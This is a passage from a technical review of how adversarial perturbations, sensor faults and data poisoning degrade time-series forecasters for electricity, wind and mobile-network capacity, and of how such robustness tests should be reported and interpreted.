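Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, was more accurate than EIDOS on clean data but less accurate at the highest noise level. Zhang and colleagues' budgets cover roughly the same range of sizes as this noise if they were in standard deviations, yet PGD multiplied TimesFM's error by 16 to 50. The comparison is loose because the models and error measures differ. Zhang and colleagues' tables include no result for random noise on TimesFM, so they don't directly show how much of the increase in error came from using the gradient.

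### A forecast the attack cannot reach

A degradation figure doesn't show whether the attacked model is still worth using. To judge that, the evaluator needs to compare the model's error under attack with the error of a simple forecast that ignores the altered inputs, such as the average demand at the same hour of the week over the previous year, taken from records the attacker can't alter. The simple forecast's error is the same with and without the attack.

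Suppose this simple forecast has an MAE of 3 MW and the neural network has a clean MAE of 2 MW. An attack that raises the network's MAE by 40%, to 2.8 MW, leaves it slightly better than the simple forecast. An attack that raises it by 75%, to 3.5 MW, makes it worse, and the utility would do better to use the simple forecast instead.

NMAE has a baseline of this kind built in, because a forecast of zero at every step has an error equal to the true value and so an NMAE of exactly 1. TimesFM's attacked NMAE of 18 on the solar data is 18 times that of predicting no solar power. On US births its score is above 30, but with an attacked NMAE of about 0.6 it still beats a forecast of zero, which is a very weak forecast of births.

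Even before any attack, some of the pretrained models did worse than a constant forecast of zero, which has an NMAE of 1. On the cloud data, the clean NMAE of every model except TimesFM was between 1.04 and 1.43. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that many well-known pretrained forecasters forecast such data inaccurately without further training. When a model's clean forecasts are this poor, a small relative rise in its error under attack is not evidence in its favour.

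Pretrained models can also have little or no advantage over a simple forecast. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared them with a random walk with drift, which repeats the last price plus its average change. For SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, the one-step error was 0.79% for the random walk, 0.80% for TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2. At 252 steps ahead, TiRex (8.34%) and Chronos-2 (8.64%) beat the random walk (9.74%). A slight attack on the one-step forecasts would therefore put the models further behind the random walk.

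A random walk forecast uses the latest reading, so an attacker who can alter that reading can also increase the forecast's error, by at most the size of the change. Running the random walk on both clean and altered inputs gives a second useful comparison, because it shows how much the error rises for a model with no learned weights.

### Ordinary sensor faults

Sensors also fail without an attacker. The accuracy a forecasting model loses to the ordinary faults an operator already expects is a rough baseline for judging the damage from an attack.

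Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulated eight sensor faults on air-quality, wind-turbine, electrical-transformer and road-traffic data, leaving the true future values unchanged. Four of the faults change the values (drift, weakened signal, noise and spikes), two distort the timing, and two remove information (a stuck sensor and a gap in the data). Severity varies at random from zero to a maximum of 0.75 standard deviations for drift, 7.5 standard deviations for a spike and half the window for a gap.

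Three numbers describe each model's accuracy: the clean MSE, the MSE under the model's worst fault, and the ratio of the two. The second number uses the worst fault because a good average over eight faults could hide a severe failure under one. On the wind-turbine data, forecasting by repeating the last reading had a clean MSE of 0.389 and an MSE of 0.514 under its worst fault, a ratio of 1.32.

Separating the ratio from the errors changed several conclusions. Chronos-2 had the second-lowest ratio on the air-quality and turbine data, but its clean error was no better than that of repeating the last reading on the air-quality data and was worse on the turbine data. It had the highest ratio of any model on the transformer and traffic data. On the air-quality data, TSMixer had a lower ratio than a GRU, but the GRU had lower error with and without faults.

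The ratio of error under faults to clean error can make a useful defence look harmful. Windmann and colleagues tested PGD adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed by PGD. On the traffic data, this training lowered the models' error under faults but raised the ratio, because the clean error fell by a larger proportion.

*TS-Fault* uses much more drastic faults. Zhao and colleagues gave each model 336 past readings and had it forecast the next 96, on six datasets and at five levels of severity. They placed each fault in a part of the window that matters for the forecast. They chose that part partly by blanking out sections and measuring how much a reference model's forecast changed. The last column gives the range across the 21 models of the median rise in MSE.

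| Fault | What happens to the input | Median rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | a brief event appears, with its timing distorted | −1% to 18% |
| Dependency fracture | related series react to a shock with the wrong delay, strength or sign | 0% to 3% |
| Regime change with gaps | trend and cycle change while readings go missing | 9% to about 87,000% |
| Cascading failure | a faulty sensor's error spreads to other series | 8% to about 10,000% |

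The three pretrained models were the worst of the 21 by both average ratio and absolute rise in MSE, so their low clean errors alone don't explain the result. The table lists them with the naive forecast, which repeats the last reading.

| Model | Clean MSE | MSE under faults | Absolute rise | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 162.2 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 165.0 | 512 |
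| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 152.4 | 366 |
| Naive forecast | 1.238 | 129.5 | 128.3 | 106 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0.047 | 1.07 |

The pretrained models' loss of accuracy looks much less unusual when compared with that of the naive forecast. Their error ratios are 3.5 to 5.3 times as high, but their absolute rises in error are only 19% to 29% larger. Most of the damage would have happened to any forecaster that follows its latest readings.

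The average ratios also depend heavily on one dataset. TimesFM's ratio was 2,090 on the electricity data and between 148 and 334 on the other five datasets. Without the electricity data, its average falls from 555 to 248, and the averages for Chronos and Moirai fall to 231 and 188. These three are still the worst of the 21 models by this measure, with NLinear next at 147.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are less robust, because the rankings by clean error and relative damage have a correlation of −0.544. But they calculate relative damage by dividing by the clean error, which by construction makes models with a low clean error look more fragile. The rank correlation recalculated from their results table is −0.48 with the average ratio but +0.04 with the absolute rise in MSE, so accuracy and absolute damage are almost unrelated across these 21 models.

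The choice between mean and median also affects the ranking. Moirai is third worst by average ratio but tenth of the 21 in the researchers' own ranking by median relative damage.

For the two most damaging faults, it is also unclear what a good forecast would be. In the regime-change test, the input shows a new trend, but the evaluator scores the forecast against the original future, in which the change never happened. A model that follows the new trend fails, even though following it would be right if the change were real. The LSTM may do well partly because its internal values can't grow beyond fixed limits, so extreme inputs barely affect its forecast. Windmann and colleagues exclude shifts in the underlying process and cascading effects from their scores because such events need a different definition of the true future.

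### Why fault tests and PGD disagree

A fault test applies the same kind of damage to every model, without using the model's gradients. PGD looks for the most harmful change to one particular model, usually within a much smaller limit. If *TS-Fault* measures errors in standardised units, as the clean MSEs suggest, an MSE of 163 means typical errors of almost 13 standard deviations. A perturbation limited to 0.1 standard deviations could hardly cause errors that large, whatever its direction.

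Two linear forecasters show how a fault test can miss a difference that PGD finds. The first has weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and the second has weights (2.0, −1.5, 0.3). Both sets add up to 0.8.

| Change to the inputs | Shift, first forecaster | Shift, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift: all readings rise by 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sensor drift: all readings rise by 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
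| PGD with a budget of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Drift of any size affects both forecasters equally, because it moves all the readings together and the second forecaster's large weights mostly cancel. PGD moves each reading in the direction that does harm given its weight, so none of the effects cancel. An engineer choosing a model for a plant with old sensors should therefore look at the loss of accuracy under drift, and one worried about falsified data should look at the loss under PGD. The table shows that a large drift can do more harm than a small attack.

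PGD's lower bound can be far from tight, and a budget based on a meter's accuracy has a physical meaning. Zhao and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call adversarial testing "a tight bound, but a physically meaningless one", although their criticism of its physical meaning holds for budgets that researchers pick as round numbers.

Training a model against PGD attacks only partly protects it against faults in the data. In Windmann and colleagues' tests, PGD adversarial training reduced the worst-fault ratio on the air-quality and turbine data, where noise was generally the most damaging fault, but not on the traffic data, where gaps and stuck sensors did the most damage.

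### What the average hides

Suppose an attack covers 100 windows, each with a clean error of 2 MW. The error rises to 2.1 MW in 95 of them and to 12 MW in the other five. The average error rises by about 30%, although no single window's error rises by close to that amount. The median rise is 5%, and the error in one window in twenty grows to six times its clean value. An operator who has to keep reserve power ready cares most about those five windows.

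Averages over models can hide opposite effects. In one set of Su and colleagues' transfer results, PGD raised the MSE of four models by 0.12% on average. The individual changes were +1.76%, +0.06%, −0.39% and −0.96%, so the perturbation made two of the models more accurate.

An average over datasets can also hide large differences between them. *t₀* (2026), which introduces another pretrained forecaster, deleted up to 75% of the input readings and compared each model's CRPS with its own clean value. When the deleted readings were scattered over a series of Covid deaths, CRPS rose to 6.5 times its clean value for t₀, 5.7 times for TiRex and 4.4 times for Chronos-2. It hardly changed on series with frequent readings from operational systems.

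An average over budgets is hard to interpret because each attack uses a single budget. If the damage were proportional both to the size of each change and to the share of readings changed, TimesFM's average score of 48.8 on the solar data would come from scores ranging from about 8 at the smallest of the sixteen budgets to about 125 at the largest. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but their scores probably still vary widely, and a reader who considers only the smallest budget realistic needs the score for that budget.

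The error also needs to be examined at each step of the forecast horizon, because one very bad step barely changes the MAE. Plotting the attacked error by step shows whether the attack degrades the forecast for the next hour, when the operator has no time to react, or for the following day.

The evaluator should also state how certain the averages are. In Zhang and colleagues' list of datasets, US births is a single series with 36 test windows, so one unusual month can affect its score. Resampling the windows with replacement gives a range of plausible averages, but overlapping windows aren't independent, so resampling them one by one makes the range too narrow. Resampling whole weeks at a time is safer.

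### A minimum report

A PGD result on a forecaster should include at least the following:

- **Errors:** the clean and attacked error in original units, in both MAE and RMSE, on the same windows. Any percentage or ratio comes after these, with a note on whether the evaluator averaged the errors or the ratios.
- **Movement:** the average distance between the attacked and the clean forecast.
- **Attack settings:** the norm, the budget in original and standardised units, the mask, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and the reference forecast for both the attack and the score.
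- **Budget curve:** the attacked error at each budget, including zero.
- **Comparisons:** the error under random noise of the same size, under a uniform shift of all readings, and from a simple forecast that uses no altered inputs. Results under common sensor faults belong here if the model will read live sensors.
- **Spread:** the median, the 95th percentile and the worst window, the error at each step of the horizon, and the share of windows beyond the operator's tolerance.
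- **Sample:** the number of series and windows, the period they cover, and an interval from resampling whole blocks of time.
- **Model:** the exact version of the weights, and whether the test series could have been in the training data.

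## From the measured drop to real-world vulnerability

Suppose PGD raises a forecaster's mean absolute error from 2 MW to 3.5 MW. To conclude that someone could harm the utility that uses this forecaster, an evaluator has to accept six further premises:

1. The attacker can write to the model's inputs.
2. The attacker knows the model, or can manage without it.
3. The attacker knows the future and can revise the past, or can manage without either.
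4. The utility's data checks miss the change.
5. The attack alters the readings but not the demand they measure.
6. The larger error causes harm.

The usual white-box test assumes the first five, because the evaluator has the model, the whole record and the true future values, and nobody is checking the data. It leaves out the sixth, because it measures the error in megawatts, not its consequences.

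### Who can write to the inputs

An evaluator's code changes the input table directly. An intruder has to get into something that supplies the table.

In the energy system that Shi and colleagues model, smart meters send readings to a local control centre, which runs the forecaster. The centre sends the forecasts to a *virtual power plant*, an operator that pools many small generators, batteries and flexible loads and trades for them on the electricity market. The attacker controls some of the meters but can't tamper with the forecasting program.

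A few compromised meters can move a forecast less when the system sums their readings with those of many others. If 10,000 homes use 0.5 kW each on average and their total has a standard deviation of 1 MW, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations is 100 kW. Doubling an average home's reading adds 0.5 kW, so the attacker needs 200 compromised meters to use the whole budget. If the utility forecasts each customer separately, one meter supplies the entire input window, so compromising that meter is enough.

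An attacker who falsifies an outside data feed at its source can affect every forecaster that uses it, though an operator can check the feed against a second provider. In *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, Yang, Liang and colleagues describe a forecaster that takes weather data from an external service. An attacker could falsify the data inside that service, on the way to the wind farm, or in the memory where the farm's computer stores them on arrival. Authenticating the transfer would block only the second route.

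An attacker gets the most control from an internal database, since it holds every reading and the whole history. But an intruder who can rewrite the database may also be able to rewrite the forecast, or the orders based on it, and would then not need a subtle perturbation. A perturbation attack still makes sense if the system separates these permissions, for example if the account that uploads meter data can't reach the control software. False inputs may also be harder to trace than a direct change to the forecast or orders, because the result looks like an ordinary bad forecast.

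Some forecasters take as input a quantity that anyone can change without breaking into a system. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, consider an attacker who alters a mobile network's recorded traffic by using the network more or less.

| Point of access | What the attacker can change | Can they rewrite past readings? |
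|---|---|---|
| One smart meter | that meter's new readings | only if the system accepts late corrections |
| Outside weather feed | the weather columns, for every user of the feed | partly, since each new forecast replaces the last |
| Internal database | every stored reading | yes |
| Shared network or grid | the real quantity, by using more or less of it | no |

### Attacking without the model

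An attacker without the weights has to rely on a transfer or a query attack.

Su and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models by applying the perturbations built on each of their four models to the other three. The table compares the average rise in MSE from these transferred attacks with the average rise from white-box attacks, for both PGD and their own summed-gradient method.

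| Dataset | PGD, own model | PGD, transferred | Summed gradients, own model | Summed gradients, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 4.6% | 3.10% | 10.9% | 6.48% |
| Electricity | 5.4% | 2.71% | 25.7% | 7.99% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 0.12% | 9.5% | 2.09% |

PGD perturbations lost a third of their effect on the transformer data when transferred to other models, half on electricity and nearly all on traffic. The average effect on traffic is close to zero mainly because SegRNN became more accurate. Its error fell by 2.3% under perturbations built on FreTS and by 3.4% under those built on TimesNet, while iTransformer's error rose by 2.4% under the FreTS perturbations.

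On ETT, perturbations built with FreTS or SegRNN as the substitute raised the other models' error by more than 4%, compared with about 2% for TimesNet or iTransformer. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the real model's architecture, and a simple substitute may even work better.

These conditions still favour the attacker, because all four models learned from the same data, with the same window and horizon, and the perturbations used the true future values. An outsider would have to gather the data first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would struggle to get full details of an operator's model. They suggest that the attacker could collect data on the chosen wind farm, train several forecasters on it and use the most accurate one as the substitute.

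A query attack needs only the model's forecasts. For example, anyone with an account can send test windows to TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting service. Liu and colleagues attacked TimeGPT and several forecasters built on language models without using gradients, training data or the true future values. Their attack tried to push each forecast toward random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input window.

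The method gets one forecast for the unaltered window and another for the window plus a small random signal. To estimate a gradient, it takes the difference between the two forecasts' distances from the target and divides it by the signal's value at each reading. It then moves every reading by the full budget according to the sign of that estimate.

The printed formula divides the difference between the two distances by the random signal. That difference is a single number shared by all the readings, so the result can have only two sign patterns, the signal's own or its exact reverse. The attack therefore chooses between two opposite random directions, which in a window of 96 readings is far weaker than following the true gradient. The paper's code may average several random signals, which would make the attack stronger than the formula suggests.

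With an attack budget of 2% of the mean, the MSE ranged from almost the same as the clean error to more than double it. The models were forecasting 48 steps from the previous 96.

| Model and data | Clean | Random noise of similar size | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, transformer data (ETTh1) | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul road traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| LLMTime with Mistral, Istanbul road traffic | 0.826 | 1.054 | 1.744 |
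| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

The largest relative rise in the table, 126% for TimeGPT on exchange rates, is hard to interpret because TimeGPT's clean error there was already 7.5 times that of iTransformer, a model trained on the dataset. The perturbation budget was also large relative to normal variation, since major currencies rarely move by 2% in a day. On road traffic, the attack raised GPT-4's error by 76%, compared with 10% for noise, which is better evidence that the search for a harmful perturbation added to the damage.

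Keeping the weights secret reduces the damage by an amount that depends heavily on the data and the model, so the accuracy loss measured under a white-box PGD attack can't substitute for a measurement of the loss an attacker without the weights would cause.

### An unknown future and a fixed past

In a running system, an attacker must choose each false value once, when the reading arrives, without knowing later demand. Ordinary PGD has neither limit, even when the evaluator restricts it to one value per timestamp.

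The linear forecaster with weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), from the latest reading to the oldest, shows how an attack weakens when past readings can't be changed. With a budget of 0.1 per reading, PGD shifts the forecast by 0.10 if it can change all three readings, but only by 0.06 if it can change just the newest. Suppose the attacker has also been altering each earlier reading as it arrived. If the harmful direction was upwards every hour, all three readings are 0.1 too high and the forecast shifts by 0.08. If the harmful direction alternated, the change to the middle reading works against the change to the newest, and the forecast shifts by only 0.02.

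Miermont and colleagues built an attack that respects both limits. Their targets forecast how much capacity a mobile network must reserve in one cell, the area that one antenna serves, for the next time interval. The attacker estimates the cell's recent traffic by listening to unencrypted control messages with ordinary radio equipment. At each interval, the attack works as follows:

1. It estimates the next interval's traffic.
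2. It asks the target model for three forecasts, one with the newest reading as it is, one with the reading raised by ε and one with it lowered by ε.
3. It computes the operator's cost for each forecast, using the estimated traffic.
4. It makes whichever change costs the operator most, and none if both would lower the cost.

The attacker raises the reading by connecting devices that generate traffic, and lowers it by disconnecting devices of their own that normally transmit constantly.

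The researchers tested the attack on 25 central cells in Milan, with readings every ten minutes, and on 30 cells from an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) dataset, with hourly readings. Each cell had its own convolutional network, which took the last six readings as input. They set ε to 10% of peak traffic.

| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost before the attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
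| Average cost after the attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts below real demand, before | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Forecasts below real demand, after | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Average change in the forecast | 20.83% | 17.16% |

The researchers simulated the attacker's traffic forecaster, rather than training one, by adding random errors to the true future traffic. The table uses the more accurate of two simulated versions, which has an MSE of 0.025 on normalised data. Real forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for hours, which random errors with an average of zero don't reproduce.

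In Milan, an attacker who knew the future exactly multiplied the cost by up to 3.1, compared with 2.4 for the attacker with the good estimate, so exact knowledge made the added cost about 50% larger. Even the less accurate estimate, with an MSE of 0.10, worked better than choosing the direction at random. The attacker needs the estimate only to decide between up and down, and a rough one is often good enough for that.

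Once the attacker stopped, the effect was largest on the next forecast, still noticeable on the one after, and then faded as the altered readings left the six-step window.

The attack needs a lot of traffic. When a cell is at a third of its peak, a change of 10% of the peak is 30% of its current traffic, and the attacker has to add or withhold that much in each ten-minute interval. The attacker in the experiments could also query the target model. Su and colleagues tested an attack that had no access to the model, but they let it see future values. Miermont and colleagues withheld the future values and allowed queries to the model. An attacker with neither advantage would probably do less damage than either study reports.

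### Passing the data checks

A data check may reject a small perturbation and accept a large one. Yang and colleagues limit their changes to 5% or 10% of each weather value so that the false data will pass simple statistical tests, such as the rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. That rule also allows much larger changes. If wind speed averages 8 metres per second with a standard deviation of 3, the rule accepts anything up to 17, so an attacker could raise a reading from 10 to 16 without triggering an alarm.

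Shi and colleagues tested a much stronger check. Six small models each use different evidence about a window, and a seventh combines their outputs. Some of the evidence comes from hiding the later part of the window, forecasting it from the earlier part and comparing the forecast with the readings received. The check therefore works before the true future is known.

They scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct; a perfect detector scores 1. The best version of their detector scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on three electricity datasets against the query attack by Liu and colleagues. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection scored between 0.15 and 0.32 on the same windows. Half the windows were altered, so even its best score, 0.32, means that it missed at least 62% of the altered ones, however many false alarms it raised.

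Those scores come from test sets in which half the windows were altered. In another comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of altered windows and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones. If one window in a thousand were altered, there would be about 23 false alarms for every correct one. An operator might then raise the alarm threshold or ignore the alarms, and either choice would let more attacks through.

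The detector also learned from examples of the attack types used to test it. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, but the two attacks they ran came from earlier papers and weren't designed to evade it. They didn't test PGD perturbations. An evaluator who knows the operator's alarm can test for evasion by limiting the attack to perturbations that don't trigger it, as Anand and Pappas did.

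Slow changes may be the hardest to notice. In a separate test on a simulated power grid, Shi and colleagues had a language-model agent read device logs for signs of intrusion. It found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands to equipment, but only two of the four that manipulated measurements on their way to the control centre. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but manipulating measurements is much more like attacking a forecaster than sending malicious commands is.

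### False readings and real changes

Scoring against the original future values assumes that the attack does not change the true outcome. Nguyen and Raff state this assumption in a footnote and call it "not absolutely true". In their house-price task, a real change in an input could also change the correct price, and a model that adjusted its prediction to match would be right.

How vulnerable a forecaster is in practice depends on whether the attacker changes the recorded data or the quantity being measured. Suppose demand is steady at 100 MW, the forecaster repeats the latest reading, and the attacker controls 2 MW of air conditioners.

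| What the attacker does | Reading and forecast | Demand in the next hour | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies the reading | 102 | 100 | +2 |
| Switches on an extra 2 MW and leaves it on | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| Switches on an extra 2 MW, then off again | 102 | 100 | +2 |
| Switches off 2 MW, then on again | 98 | 100 | −2 |

The labels in a PGD test describe the first case correctly. In the second case, the forecast is exactly right, but using the same labels would give an error of 2 MW. In the last two cases, the attacker causes an error as large as a false reading would, without falsifying anything. Those readings are accurate, so no data check can reject them as false, but the attacker has to control real equipment and switch it at the right moments.

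The attack on mobile networks is also a real change of this kind. Suppose a cell would carry 0.40 of its peak traffic in the next interval, and the network reserves 0.48 based on the clean forecast. The attacker disconnects devices now, which lowers the forecast and the reserved capacity to 0.39. If the devices reconnect in the next interval, demand is 0.40 and the cell falls short. If they stay disconnected, demand is 0.30 and the reserved capacity is more than enough.

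Miermont and colleagues choose each change using an estimate of the next interval's traffic that leaves out the attacker's next move. They don't state whether the final score counts the attacker's own traffic as demand. If it doesn't, some of the reported shortfalls would disappear when the devices stayed off, and others would grow when the attacker added traffic.

An evaluator who wants to test real changes needs to know how much the forecast *should* move. Nguyen and Raff face the same problem when they train models to resist attack. They want to penalise a model only when its output changes more than the true quantity would, but they don't know the true function. As a rough guide, they take the nearest training example and allow the output to move by as much as the two examples' true values differ. The evaluator could do something similar by finding past days with nearly the same readings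 and checking how far apart demand was afterwards.

### When an error costs money

MAE and MSE treat a forecast that is 4 MW too high and one that is 4 MW too low as equally bad. Few operators would. The mobile-network study trained and scored its models on a cost function called α-OMC, designed for operators who pay penalties when they break a *service-level agreement*, a contract that guarantees customers enough capacity. If z is the reserved capacity minus the real demand, the version in the experiments is:

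- cost = 1 − 0.1z when z ≤ 0 (too little capacity)
- cost = 1 − 10z when 0 < z ≤ 0.1
- cost = z − 0.1 when z > 0.1 (more spare capacity than necessary)

Any shortfall costs about 1, however small, and the cheapest outcome is to have 0.1 to spare.

| Capacity minus demand | Squared error | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.0004 | 1.002 |
| +0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.20 |
| +0.10 | 0.0100 | 0 |
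| +0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.08 |
| +0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.20 |

The smallest error in the table has by far the highest cost, which also explains the difference between the two datasets. The clean cost was the same for both, and the attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts, 21% in Milan and 17% in the ITU data. But the Milan forecasts more often lay just above real demand, so a shift of the same size took more of them below it. An evaluator who measured only how far the forecasts moved would have judged the two systems almost equally vulnerable.

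Wind power has a similar asymmetry. The RMSE that Heinrich and colleagues reported for their wind-farm model doesn't show whether the attack made the forecasts too high or too low. Suppose a farm sells its forecast output in advance at €50 per MWh. If it sells 20 MWh and generates 16, it has to buy the missing 4 MWh, say at €120, and earns €280 less than it would have with a correct forecast. If it sells 12 MWh and generates 16, it sells the surplus at, say, €30 and earns only €80 less.

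Timing can matter even more. On an evening when the grid is short of power and replacing the missing power costs €1,000 per MWh, a forecast that is 0.5 MWh too high costs €475. An attacker who knows which evenings are tight can do more damage with a small error on such an evening than with a large one on an ordinary day.

A forecast error can also matter to a virtual power plant because it changes a decision. Suppose real net load is 50 MW at 5 p.m., 54 MW at 6 p.m., and lower at all other hours. The operator has a battery that can supply 10 MW for one hour and uses it in the hour with the highest forecast load.

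| Forecast for 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. | Hour the battery runs | Highest load after the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: 50 and 53 | 6 p.m. | 50 MW |
| Attacked: 52 and 51 | 5 p.m. | 54 MW |
| Every hour 5 MW too high: 55 and 58 | 6 p.m. | 50 MW |

The attack in the middle row raises the MAE over the whole day by only 0.17 MW, but it leaves the battery empty when the peak arrives. The uniform error in the last row raises the MAE by almost 5 MW without changing the battery's schedule, although it would still cost money if the operator bought power for the extra load.

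Researchers have measured little of the real-world harm from attacks on energy forecasts. Shi and colleagues warn that false readings could cause wrong market orders or needless power cuts, but their experiments measure detection and the distance between forecasts, not the effect on bids. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which tampering with forecasts of grid inertia, the grid's resistance to sudden changes in frequency, significantly increased operating costs. The harm also depends on the operator's reserves. A utility that already keeps 5 MW ready for ordinary forecast errors can absorb an error of 3.5 MW, unless another problem occurs at the same time.

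### When PGD understates the risk

The premises so far are mostly reasons to expect less damage than PGD measures. The measurement can also be too low.

The search may have been weak, as with TimeMoE, where a query attack did more damage than PGD. A strong search can also maximize the wrong objective. If a forecast reserves 0.08 more capacity than the network needs and an attacker can move it by 0.10, PGD on squared error pushes the forecast further up, to +0.18. The squared error grows fivefold, but the operator's cost falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The harmful attack pushes the forecast down to −0.02, which lowers the squared error by 94% but raises the cost to 1.002. An evaluator who reported the first attack would report a change that saves the operator money as a loss of accuracy, and would miss the one that causes a shortfall.

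Running PGD on the operator's cost function doesn't always solve this. Suppose the forecast is 0.12 too high and the attacker can move it by 0.15. Above +0.10, the cost rises slowly with spare capacity, so PGD follows the gradient up to +0.27, where the cost is 0.17. Moving the forecast down to −0.03 would cost the operator 1.003, but PGD doesn't go that way because the cost falls at first. The evaluator can avoid this by running two targeted attacks, one that raises the forecast and one that lowers it, and keeping the result that costs the operator more. The attack on mobile networks also tries both directions.

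The budget can also be too small. In the same study, doubling ε from 5% to 10% of peak traffic increased the damage more than a better estimate of the future did. A test at a small budget therefore understates the risk to an operator who runs no data checks.

PGD also keeps the weights fixed, so it can't measure the effect of poisoning. Miermont and colleagues trained new models on attacked data alone and tested them on two and a half weeks of clean data from Milan. The table gives the increase in cost compared with models trained on clean data. Each column is for a different way the attacker chose the direction of each change.

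| ε, share of peak traffic | At random | With a rough estimate | With a good estimate | Knowing the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The most effective attack at forecast time did the least damage when used to poison training data, and random changes did the most lasting harm. The researchers suggest that well-aimed perturbations form regular patterns that a model can learn without losing accuracy on clean data, while random ones act as noise. The increase of 0.25 is large beside the original models' error of 0.13 on clean data. A utility that retrains every month would probably lose less accuracy, because it would mix a few altered days with many clean ones. But a model that does well under PGD could still lose accuracy if someone feeds it bad data for weeks.

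### Incidents outside the laboratory

Shi and colleagues and Miermont and colleagues both set out to show that the threat is practical, but neither group reports a confirmed attack on a working forecaster. Shi and colleagues cite two real events in the energy sector. In 2016, the Industroyer malware caused a blackout by sending commands to grid equipment. In 2026, US federal agencies warned that state-sponsored hackers were exploiting the industrial controllers that run machinery at energy and water facilities. Both events involved control systems and did not depend on a model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs.

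These events support the first premise, since they show that intruders do get into energy networks. They don't support the others, and it is unclear why someone who can switch off equipment would bother to bias a forecast. One possible motive is money, because a trader could profit from a forecast that is slightly wrong in a known direction without anyone noticing an attack.

The lack of a documented attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company has little reason to report one, and an operator could easily mistake a falsified input for a faulty sensor or a bad forecast. Miermont and colleagues point out that researchers rarely get access to deployed forecasting models, so nearly all the evidence comes from models the researchers trained on public data.

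### The bound and the comparison

The error PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst error within the budget, whether or not the six premises hold. If PGD finds an error of 3.5 MW, a utility that requires an error below 3 MW for every input in the budget can reject the model. A utility that can accept 4 MW can't approve the model based on this result, because the search may have missed a worse input.

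The result also supports comparisons between models, provided that the attack came equally close to each model's worst case. Su and colleagues show how this condition can fail. On the electricity data, white-box PGD raised the error of FreTS by 6.4% and that of iTransformer by 5.2%, so iTransformer looked slightly more robust. But perturbations built on FreTS raised iTransformer's error by 7.0%, more than PGD did using iTransformer's own gradients. On ETT, PGD raised FreTS's error by 5.1% and iTransformer's by 3.4%, but the FreTS perturbations raised iTransformer's error by 5.1% too.

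An evaluator comparing several forecasters can guard against this with little extra computation by testing each model on the perturbations built for all of them and keeping its largest error on each window.
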